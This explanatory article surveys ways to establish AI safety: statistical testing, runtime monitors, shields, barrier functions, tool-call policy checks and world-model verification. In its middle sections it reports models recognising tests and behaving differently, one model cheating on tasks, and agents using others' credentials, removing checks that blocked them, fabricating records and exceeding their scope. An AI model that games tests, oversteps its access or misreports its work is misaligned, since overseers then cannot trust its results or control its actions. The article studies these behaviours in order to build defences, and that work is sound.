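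They then used a verifier to bound the difference between each stand-in and the layer it represents. The difference was substantial throughout and grew in later layers. Retraining one stand-in to take account of the verifier's bounds reduced the proved limit by about 90 per cent, but only two or three of its 20 strongest features were certain to stay active when the wording changed. Combining the single-layer results into one about the whole model would require each layer's bounds to cover everything the previous layer can produce. The sets of inputs they verified for the sixth layer of GPT-2 were about five times too small for this.

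### Replacing the network with code

A more radical proposal is to use the network only to discover a method, then have ordinary code carry out that method. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued for this in 2023 as part of a plan for provably safe AI. Developers would train a network, have software extract what it has learned as a program, prove that the program meets a specification, and discard the network.

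As with code from a language model, the extraction does not have to be reliable, because the proof is about the extracted program and holds even if that program does not behave exactly like the network.

*Opening the AI black box* (2024), by Eric Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues, describes a first attempt to turn trained networks into Python code, which they call a modest step. Their system, MIPS, works on small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and keep a record, called the state, of what came before. MIPS first tries to express the state as whole numbers or bits. It then converts the network into a table that gives the next state and output for each state and input. Finally, it searches for short formulas that reproduce the table and writes them in Python.

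The researchers tried MIPS on 62 simple tasks with numbers and sequences, such as adding two binary numbers. It produced a correct program for 32 of them. OpenAI's GPT-4, which received examples of each task and wrote code directly, solved 30 but missed 13 that MIPS solved. The researchers checked whether the programs gave the right outputs. The formal proof that Tegmark and Omohundro envisage would be a further step.

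Since then, the alternative has improved more than extraction has. For tasks with a clear specification, language models can now write a program and its proof without anyone first training a separate network. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal remains attractive for tasks that a network has learned but nobody knows how to program, though explanations are least complete for those tasks. According to Ladner and Althoff, methods that trace the computation in the original model did not scale to the most capable language models as of September 2026.

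Extraction would not remove the need for a specification either. Suppose software could turn a pedestrian detector into a million lines of readable code. Engineers could inspect the rules, find some that are plainly wrong and prove limits on what the code does. But they could not prove the code correct, because they would still have no formal definition of a pedestrian.

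## How much can testing establish where proof is out of reach?

Engineers who can't define a pedestrian formally can still test a detector on thousands of labelled pictures and count its mistakes. These tests can support a numerical claim about how often the system fails. Engineers can work out how many tests a given claim needs with a short calculation.

### The 3/n rule

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the chances of another. The probability that *n* trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A 95 per cent confidence limit excludes every value of *p* that would make such a clean run less than 5 per cent likely. The largest value that remains satisfies

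(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. So if *n* independent trials show no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence.

To show that a system fails less than once in a thousand trials, an engineer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. The insulin pump, which sets a dose every five minutes, would complete them in about ten and a half days. If one trial fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials, and the engineer would need about 4,700 trials.

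For a machine that runs continuously, testing is counted in hours instead of trials. Showing that it fails no more than once in 10,000 hours takes 30,000 failure-free hours, which a hundred copies can complete in under two weeks. But showing that an airliner meets its limit of about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft.

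### Attempts to shorten the test

Butler and Finelli (1993) examined several ways around this problem for NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, which is ten times stricter than one failure in a billion hours. At that rate, even a single failure would take over a million years of testing on average with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

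Engineers can extrapolate from a program's improvement as they repair bugs, but finding enough bugs to meet the target may take too long. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs. But each remaining bug causes failures less often than the one before, and finding the twenty-third would take about 340,000 years.

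Slow systems are an exception. If a system receives one input a month and engineers can test an input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. A flight computer, however, handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that rate would save no time. Someone also has to check whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by asking how much confidence a record without failures justifies. Someone who initially treats all failure rates as equally plausible should give a system that has run for *t* hours without failure a probability of *t*/(*t* + *s*) of surviving another *s* hours. A year without failure therefore justifies only a 50% probability of a second. Justifying a higher probability requires other evidence, such as a proof or the record of similar systems. Littlewood's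 *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* describes the levels of reliability that people can claim with scientific justification as "relatively modest".

### What driverless cars have shown

In 2016 the research organisation RAND applied the same statistics to cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/*n* rule, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports this figure from RAND's study. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would require about 96 fatal crashes, which would take nearly 9 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, concluded that the industry needed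 other methods of testing. At the time no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, according to Fortune (2016).

Alphabet's Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost the distance in RAND's calculation. At the 2016 rate, human drivers would be expected to have about three fatalities over that distance, too few for a useful comparison. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that the company has not yet driven enough miles to assess fatal crashes separately. Less serious crashes are much more common, so a fleet can produce clear results about them sooner.

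| Type of crash | Driverless, per million miles | Human, per million miles | Difference | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | Waymo |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | Waymo |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | Waymo |
| Serious enough to report to the police | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% | IIHS |

The first row is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 expected at the human rate. The last row comes from an independent study of Waymo's cars by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), and Smart Cities Dive gives its rates. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the study covered about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers had to judge from each report whether a reasonable person would have told the police about the crash, and they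 counted 64 crashes that met this test. Waymo's rate of these crashes was 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so the institute could not calculate their rates.

The figures for human driving include drunk drivers and old cars. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics argue the comparison mainly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. Waymo defends including them because it wants to measure the effect on traffic as it is. The comparison covers surface streets in cities with little snow, and Waymo was changing its software while the miles accumulated. The results are strong evidence that these cars have injured fewer people in these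 cities than human drivers would have, but weaker evidence about how safe a new software release would be or how safely the cars would drive in a snowy winter.

### Tests that differ from real use

The 3/*n* rule depends on three assumptions, all of which can fail with AI: testers draw their cases at random from the conditions of use, the trials are independent, and the system behaves the same way in testing as in use.

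Suppose a company tests a chatbot on 3,000 prompts, made up of 100 questions with 30 wordings each. If the chatbot responds alike to all wordings of a question, the company has effectively run 100 trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. The pump's readings have the same weakness, because ten uneventful days may not include a night with a fever.

The way people use AI models also changes. OpenAI had five of its models write new replies to about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, an older public collection, and compared the rates of 19 kinds of bad behaviour with its estimates for current use. It warns that old conversations may not reveal the same failures as current ones, or reveal them at the same rates. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, also from OpenAI, proposes having a new model continue recent anonymised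 conversations. This keeps the test closer to current use, though people may ask a more capable model for things they never asked its predecessor.

Deliberate attacks break the assumption that prompts arrive at random. If one prompt in a million makes a model give dangerous instructions, a test of 3,000 random prompts will miss it 99.7 per cent of the time, and most users will never come across it. But an attacker who finds that prompt can reuse it and share it. Testers therefore have to search for weaknesses as an attacker would. If they find none, the value of that result depends on their skill and effort, and no formula converts it into a failure rate.

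### Models that recognise tests

People often behave differently when they are being tested, but ordinary software seldom does unless somebody programmed it to cheat. Language models can now recognise signs of a test, such as invented data or an obstacle that looks too convenient, and mention them in their written reasoning. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), a summary of a talk by Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research, gives the rate of such mentions as 1–2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 per cent for a later experimental model. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no such recognition to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

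The most informative measurement so far comes from OpenAI. Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) compared six models in a safety test and in similar real situations. The test measured whether an agent respects a warning it comes across during a long task. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test runs, the models voiced suspicion that they were being tested, compared with only 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real runs.

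All six models did worse when they suspected a test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, probably because many guessed the wrong purpose. Models that recognised the test was about respecting warnings succeeded in 61.3 per cent of attempts. Those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions succeeded in 22.8 per cent, perhaps because they mistook the warning for one of those instructions. Performance did not change significantly when Hsu and Arnesen told models only that they were being evaluated, but telling them a correct or incorrect purpose shifted it substantially in opposite directions. The real situations matched the test only roughly, and six models from one company are a small sample.

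A week later peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reported a different result for an Anthropic model. In the experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 had a tempting opportunity to cheat on a task. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. The results come from a single environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a programming task that nobody had designed as a trap, so its good scores on obvious traps may overstate its honesty elsewhere.

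Running more tests does not solve the problem of a model recognising when it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of its tests and misbehaves only when it doesn't think it is being tested. Then only (1 − *r*)*n* of *n* clean tests are informative, and the upper limit on its failure rate when it doesn't suspect a test rises from 3/*n* to 3/((1 − *r*)*n*). If *r* is 0.8, only 600 of 3,000 clean tests are informative, and the limit rises from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent. If the model recognises every test, the clean results set no limit.

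Researchers also have no reliable way to measure *r*, since a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. More realistic tests help for a time, but Infobae reports that OpenAI finds each generation of models better at noticing inconsistencies, so a setting that convinced one generation may not convince the next. Testers cannot correct their results by a fixed amount either, because recognising a test made OpenAI's models look worse and Fable 5.2 look better.

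### Using one AI to check another

If people can't run or grade enough tests, they can have a second model review the first model's work. Suppose, for illustration, that the first model makes an error in 1 per cent of tasks and the reviewer misses one error in ten. Only one task in a thousand then ends with an undetected error. But if the reviewer shares the first model's misunderstandings and misses six errors in ten, six tasks in a thousand do.

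Engineers also hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail independently. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program that vote on each answer. Each version is wrong once in a million runs. If their errors are independent, two versions are wrong together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, the rate could be as high as one failure in a hundred hours.

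In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions from the same specification, and the researchers ran each one on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs on average. If they had failed independently, at least two would have failed together on no more than about 170 of the million inputs, but this happened on 1,255. The result ruled out independence at the 99 per cent confidence level, and other researchers later confirmed it.

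The programmers didn't need to copy from one another for this to happen, because some inputs are harder for everyone. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on a given input, and let *p* be its average over all inputs. In 1985 Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed that the probability that two versions both fail is

*p*² + Var(θ),

where Var(θ) is the variance of θ, a measure of how much the difficulty varies between inputs. The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Suppose *p* is 0.0007, but all the failures fall on the hardest 1 per cent of inputs, where θ is 0.07. Two versions then fail together 100 times as often as independence predicts.

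Language models have more in common than those students did, since they learn from overlapping data by similar methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. With four options, models picking a wrong answer at random would match a third of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when different companies had built them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. Both studies predate the current models, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from reviewing an agent's work.

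A reviewer that tends to make the same errors as the model it checks still catches some of them, and those findings can be valuable. OpenAI gives auditing agents a lot of computing power to search for bad behaviour in its models. According to Infobae, the agents found models that had used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress, and fabricated records without telling the user. A person can confirm each of these findings in the logs, so the auditor's independence matters most when it reports no problems. In the WildChat study, a judge based on GPT-5 Thinking graded models that included GPT-5 Thinking and three successors. Any blind spot the judge shared with them would have lowered the count of failures.

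### What a test can reveal that a proof cannot

A test runs the real system, including the compiler, operating system and hardware that a proof assumes will work correctly. Every mile a Waymo car drives also tests its cameras, its brakes and its developers' assumptions about other drivers.

Testing can also show that a specification is wrong. In a trial with a simulated patient, the insulin pump that never gives insulin would let glucose climb within hours, exposing the missing requirement even if nobody had thought of it. The 1997 test of Mars Polar Lander's legs revealed false touchdown signals. No proof about the software could have revealed them, because such a proof has to start from a description of what the sensors do.

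## Can a checked program keep an unverified AI within limits?

Engineers can put a small, verified program between an AI and whatever it controls, and that program can enforce certain limits however badly the AI behaves. Similarly, verified code on DARPA's drone confined an unverified camera program to its own compartment. The camera program didn't need access to the flight controls, but an AI that drives a car has to send commands to the car. The program in between, called a runtime monitor, therefore has to check each command and block or replace any that breaks a stated rule.

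### The Simplex architecture

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and explains it with sorting. Suppose engineers have a slow sorting program that they have proved correct and a fast one that they can't verify. They run the fast program first, but allow it only to rearrange the items, not to add, change or delete any. A verified checker then confirms in one pass that the output is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is therefore always correct, no matter who or what supplies the fast program.

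Commands to a machine are harder to check, because a program often can't tell whether a given steering command is the right one. The Simplex architecture, which Sha developed for such machines, allows any command that leaves the machine in a state from which it can still recover. It has three parts:

- an advanced controller, which is capable but unverified, such as a neural network;
- a safety controller, which is simple enough to verify and only has to keep the machine safe;
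- a verified decision module, which switches to the safety controller before the advanced one can take the machine beyond recovery.

Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight software was new and complex, and its secondary software used the control laws of the older 747. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the conditions the secondary software can handle. In this case, trust in the simpler software came from more than 25 years of use.

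Because the proof covers only the other two parts, the AI can be as complex as its developers like, and they can replace it without repeating the proof. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) count this among the main benefits in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, but warn that a monitor doesn't remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

Even the safety controller can go unverified if a program checks its plans during operation. Checking a plan is easier than finding one, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one in proof-carrying code. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proved that this arrangement is safe. In its simulations of groups of F-16 aircraft, neural networks occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the checks prevented collisions.

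### Stopping a car in time

Suppose an AI drives a car at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and the brakes can slow the car by 5 m/s². The stopping distance is

*v*²/(2*a*) = 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres.

The monitor has to act while the car can still avoid a collision. At 30 metres the car has broken no rule, but a collision is already unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no rule, from the safe set, which contains the states from which the system can keep obeying the rules forever. The monitor has to keep the car in the safe set.

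The monitor also needs a margin, because it checks only at intervals. If it runs every 0.1 seconds and the speed stays constant in between, the car covers 2 metres from one check to the next. The monitor can therefore let the AI continue only if at least 42 metres remain, which is the 40 metres needed to stop plus those 2. At 41 metres, waiting for the next check would leave only 39, so the monitor must brake immediately. This rule preserves the invariant that the car has at least its stopping distance left at every check.

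The number 42 depends on several assumptions:

- **The speed is constant between checks.** If the AI can accelerate at 3 m/s² during the interval, the car needs 43.2 metres.
- **The brakes always deliver 5 m/s².** If a wet road reduces this to 3 m/s², stopping takes 66.7 metres.
- **The brakes respond at once.** A delay of 0.3 seconds adds 6 metres.
- **The sensors are right.** They have to detect the obstacle and measure its distance and the car's speed correctly.
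- **The obstacle stays where it is.** An oncoming car would shorten the distance from both ends.
- **The monitor runs on time.** *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee fails if an operating-system fault crashes the safety controller or the decision module.
- **Stopping is safe.** It would not be on a railway crossing.

An engineer can allow for most of these by widening the margin, but the car will then brake more often when there is no need.

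### A monitor that has saved pilots

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter is good evidence that a monitor can work in practice. The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled its wings level and pulled up, and carries out that manoeuvre when the path, with a buffer, meets the terrain. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014.

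The unverified controller here was a person, but the design problem is the same with an AI. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the requirements were, in order of priority, to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. Putting collision prevention last makes sense if interference would lead pilots to switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably have that effect, leaving pilots with no protection.

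To find an acceptable margin, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

### Shielding an AI while it learns

An AI makes mistakes during reinforcement learning, and some mistakes are unacceptable even once. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) therefore describes how to compute a monitor, called a shield, before training starts. The computation requires a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment.

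One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve adds between 1 and 2 litres per second, while users draw between 0 and 1. To limit wear, the valve has to stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The AI has to learn when to open the valve so as to save energy. If it opened the valve at 94 litres and nobody used any water, the tank could be full three seconds later. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve above 93 litres.

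Software finds such limits by treating the problem as a game, in which the environment can always make the worst move that the model allows:

1. Start with all the states that break no rule.
2. Remove every state in which, whatever the AI does, the environment could force it out of the set.
3. Repeat the second step until there is nothing left to remove.

In each remaining state, at least one action is certain to lead to another remaining state. The shield allows all such actions and blocks the rest. The game for the water tank has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

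In one experiment, a simulated car had to learn to drive around a block without hitting the walls. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In *Seaquest*, a submarine video game, the shield prevented all violations of two rules about when to surface, without changing performance.

So shielding had no drawback in these experiments, but the experiments were small simulations for which the researchers had a suitable model. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies AIs that learn from a fixed set of past data. With little data, the shielded AIs were safe but so cautious that they earned a reward just above zero. They still did better than the unshielded AIs.

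A shield usually has to stay in place after training, because an AI that is rewarded for the result when the shield replaces its unsafe action with a safe one can learn to keep proposing the unsafe action. The guarantee also holds only while the environment fits the model. Alshiekh and colleagues count any departure from the model as a win for the shield. If a faulty valve let in 3 litres per second, the tank could overflow without contradicting the theorem.

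### Barrier functions

The car's monitor switches suddenly from no braking to full braking. A barrier function allows a gentler correction. It is a quantity *h* that is at least zero in every safe state and negative outside the safe set. For the car, *h* can be the distance that would remain after a full stop:

*h* = *d* − *v*²/10,

where *d* is the distance to the obstacle. The monitor, in this case called a safety filter, allows only commands that satisfy

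d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*,

where α is a positive constant. When *h* is large, it may fall quickly, but the closer it gets to zero, the more slowly it has to fall. It can never drop below *h*(0)e^(−α*t*), so if it starts at zero or above, it stays there. In the standard version, which *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) sets out, the filter picks the permitted command closest to the one the AI proposed.

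At 20 metres per second and with α = 1 per second, the condition limits the car's acceleration to at most −5 + *h*/4 m/s². At 80 metres from the obstacle, the AI may accelerate at up to 5 m/s², and at 60 metres it may no longer accelerate. At 50 metres it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and at 40 metres it must brake fully. The filter acts earlier than the Simplex monitor, but gently at first.

Experiments with robots show large reductions in collisions, with varying drawbacks. *SAGE* (2026) studies robots that work with people. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) studies a robot arm that follows instructions near moving hazards, and *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026) tests navigation among 20 obstacles.

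| Experiment | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SAGE*, standard training | 127.5 per 1,000 time steps | 1.9 per 1,000 | 67.3% | 59.3% |
| *Multi-Link Safety Filtering* | 65.6% of attempts | 27.3% | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* | 19.4% of attempts | 10.8% | 80.6% | 89.2% |

In the first experiment, the filter lowered the success rate by eight percentage points. A training method designed to work with the filter more than made up for this, reaching 71.0 per cent success with 0.5 collision steps per thousand. In the second experiment, the change in the success rate was not statistically significant. In the third, every attempt without a collision seems to have counted as a success, so the filter could hardly have lowered the success rate.

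The theorem rules out collisions, but they still occurred in all three experiments. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* attributes this to assumptions that fail in practice. When the motors have limited strength, avoiding several obstacles can require incompatible commands. The theorem also assumes the filter acts continuously, but it runs at intervals.

A filter can also make a learned controller perform worse by pushing the robot into situations its training did not cover. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025), a robot succeeded in 43 per cent of attempts with a person present when it used a barrier-function filter, and in 80 per cent when it used a filter that kept it to its intended path.

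### Rules for an agent's tool calls

A language-model agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests such as "pay £40 to this account". Ordinary software carries out these requests, so it can check them first. *ActGov* (2026) describes a monitor that extracts the relevant facts from the call and from what has happened so far, compares them with a set of policies, and returns "allow" or "deny". The tool runs only if the verdict is "allow". The same check applies whether the model has made a mistake or is following instructions that an attacker hid in a web page.

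Some rules concern the order of calls. AGENT-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), can reject a call if the agent has not authenticated the user first. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) explains that checking calls one at a time isn't enough, because an attacker can steer an agent into a sequence of calls that is harmful even though each call is ordinary. For example, an agent may have good reasons to read a confidential file and to send an email, but not to send the file's contents to a stranger. The monitor therefore needs a record of earlier calls.

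That record has to come from a reliable source. The monitor in *NOMOS* (2026) uses only tool results and the user's messages, so an agent can't get a customer a refund by writing that a manager has approved it. The check takes microseconds and doesn't use a language model. Other systems use a second model to decide whether a tool call is acceptable. This lets them apply vaguer rules, but it makes the limit depend on another unverified component.

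An agent can't break a rule that the monitor enforces exactly, provided that every call passes through the monitor and the monitor's facts are right. This doesn't necessarily reduce the number of tasks the agent completes. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that small checks written in Python improved both safety and task completion on a benchmark. Without the checks, the agent made calls that broke the policy and silently corrupted the data, so it could no longer complete the task correctly. People wrote the checks by hand, and there were only four, so the result shows what good rules can achieve once someone has them.

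### Which rules can be exact

A spending cap is easy to state exactly. If the limit is *L* and the agent has already spent *S*, the monitor allows a payment *p* only if *S* + *p* ≤ *L*. An engineer still has to decide what period the limit covers, whether pending payments count, and how to handle simultaneous payments. But these questions have definite answers, and ordinary code can enforce them.

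How well a monitor can enforce a rule about files depends on the agent's tools. *Tether* (2026) compares several ways to write a policy for an agent that prepares a report and must not upload a copy of a certain file. If the agent has separate tools for writing and copying files, the monitor can record each copy and block its upload. If the agent has a general shell, which accepts any command as text, the policy can only approximate the rule. There are countless ways to copy a file with shell commands, and by Rice's theorem no procedure can determine correctly what every program will do, so the monitor has to block some harmless commands or miss some harmful ones. Developers can avoid much of the problem by giving the agent narrower tools.

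| Rule | What the monitor needs | Can it be exact? |
|---|---|---|
| Spend no more than £200 a day | A record of payments | Yes |
| Authenticate the customer before opening the account | The order of earlier calls | Yes |
| Never upload a copy of this file | A record of every copy | With narrow file tools, but not with a general shell |
| Send nothing confidential | A definition or label for confidential material | Only as far as the labels are right |
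| Do only what the user wanted | The user's intent | No |

### Staying within what the user wanted

AI agents exceeded their authorised scope on several occasions in 2026. A monitor can enforce a scope that someone has written down as a list of files, accounts and amounts, but people usually describe a task in a sentence or two. If a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of photographs, the agent needs permission to delete some of them. A call that deletes a blurred duplicate has the same form as one that deletes the only picture of a grandparent. The agent's permissions allow both, and only the user can say which one the request covered.

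Translating a written policy into code doesn't solve this. *NOMOS* warns that if the translation contains a faulty rule, a monitor without judgement will enforce that rule "exactly as written".

In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), calling an agent "certified" can mean either that the monitor enforces a rule, with fixed tests deciding whether each condition holds, or that the risk stays below a bound under stated statistical assumptions. Neither guarantees that the agent's actions are safe in every sense that matters to people. Suppose the rule is to block emails unrelated to the task, and a language model decides which emails are unrelated. The monitor can be guaranteed to block every email the model labels unrelated, but the model may mislabel some emails.

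Blocking a call can also do harm. A car can fall back on its brakes, but an agent's monitor usually falls back on refusing the call, which is safe only if the task can safely be left half-finished. For example, an agent might cancel a customer's old insurance and then be unable to buy the new policy because of a spending cap. The customer would be uninsured even though the agent had obeyed every rule. A monitor that checked later steps in advance, like the shield on the water tank, would have blocked the cancellation until it was clear the new policy would fit under the cap.

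When a rule can't settle a case, the monitor can pass it to a person. This works for occasional doubtful calls, but if questions are frequent, users might approve everything or switch the monitor off, as the F-16 pilot predicted pilots would after a false alarm.

### Limits on behaviour, not good results

Sha's sorting system guarantees a good result because a program can check everything that matters about a sorted list. No program can fully check whether a car journey, a medical treatment or a tidied folder is what someone needed, so a monitor can guarantee only that the AI stays within stated limits, as long as the assumptions hold. The same restriction would apply to "gatekeepers", which are proposed checks of this kind for much more powerful AI. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann now thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely.

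Such limits are still valuable because they let people use a capable controller that nobody can verify while ruling out some of the worst things it could do. But how well the AI works within the limits depends on the AI. A monitor that checks an insulin pump only for overdoses would not step in if the pump gave too little insulin after every meal.

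## Can a proof about software guarantee results in the physical world?

A proof about software can guarantee a physical result only with the help of a world model, a mathematical description of the environment that predicts what the software's actions will cause. The theorem then has the form "if the model is right, the result follows". In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose using such theorems for powerful AI, including systems more intelligent than people. Their proposal has three parts:

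- a world model, which predicts the effects of the AI's outputs;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which checks the AI or its outputs against the specification and issues a certificate that other people can check.

The world model allows the specification to cover outcomes. For the insulin pump, engineers could require the patient's glucose to stay above 70, instead of requiring the pump to give no insulin when the reading is below 70. The AI can remain a black box if each output must pass the verifier before it takes effect.

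### Balancing a power grid

Grid operators must match electricity supply to demand from second to second. AI could help them do this more cheaply, but the lack of safety guarantees has kept operators from adopting it, according to *SAGEflex*, the ZERO Institute's description of an Oxford research project. The following example is simplified, and its numbers are invented.

When generation *G* falls below demand *D*, the turbines in the power stations slow down, and the grid's frequency *f* drops below its normal 50 hertz. If *E* is the energy stored in the spinning turbines, the rate of change is

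d*f*/d*t* = 50(*G* − *D*)/(2*E*).

This equation is the core of the world model. The model also assumes that no more than 1.5 gigawatts of generation fails in any half-hour, that the turbines store at least 150 gigawatt-seconds, and that batteries replace any lost power within one second. The specification requires the frequency to stay at or above 49.5 hertz.

Every half-hour the AI proposes a plan for which power stations to run and how many batteries to hold in reserve. The verifier checks the worst case, a loss of 1.5 gigawatts, which lowers the frequency by 50 × 1.5/(2 × 150) = 0.25 hertz per second. The frequency drops by at most 0.25 hertz before the batteries take over, so if it starts at 49.8 hertz or higher, it can't fall below 49.55. The verifier can therefore certify any plan that keeps enough turbines spinning and enough batteries ready, however the AI arrived at it.

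### Grading the three parts

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if someone succeeded in building it. The scale for world models goes from 0 to 5.

| Level | World model | For the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so the assumptions stay hidden in the training data | An AI trained on past operation |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A network that predicts the frequency |
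| 2 | Learned models of cause and effect, tested against human-made ones | A learned model compared with the engineers' equations |
| 3 | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | The equation above, with audited figures for each power station |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics | A proof that the equation follows from those laws |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world | Out of reach for the frequency, which depends on the power stations |

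One system can combine several levels. People are especially hard to model, and demand depends on what millions of them do. Engineers can require the proof to cover a range of possible behaviours instead of predicting what people will do. A wider range is more likely to include their actual behaviour, but fewer plans will pass.

Specifications range from Level 0 to Level 7. Level 0 has no specification, Level 1 relies on human judges' intuitions, and Level 2 uses a black-box AI to interpret a rule written in everyday language. The frequency limit is at Level 3, which covers handwritten rules for properties that are fairly easy to formalise. But a plan could meet this limit by cutting off power to a whole city. Engineers might need Level 4 to forbid dangerous power cuts, because a logical rule at that level can rely on a neural network to recognise something like a hospital at risk. At Level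 5, AI writes the rules and people audit each part. Level 6 requires comprehensive handwritten rules, and Level 7 requires a specification of everything that people might want in any situation. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the obstacles to specifying correct behaviour are theoretical as well as practical.

A Level 0 verifier gives no quantitative guarantee. Levels 1 to 3 are increasingly systematic tests, Levels 4 and 5 are automated searches for failures, and Levels 6 and 7 are searches that would cover every input if they ran forever. A Level 8 verifier can also calculate how much it has left uncovered when it stops. A Level 9 verifier gives a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure, and a formal proof makes that limit zero. At Level 10, people can also read and check the proof.

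Dalrymple and colleagues consider only Levels 8 to 10 strong enough. They think Level 9 suffices for formal proofs, because people need to understand only the checker. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark mentions a 350-line proof checker. A high grade for one part can't make up for a low grade in another, so even a perfect proof about an unreliable simulator gives little assurance about the grid.

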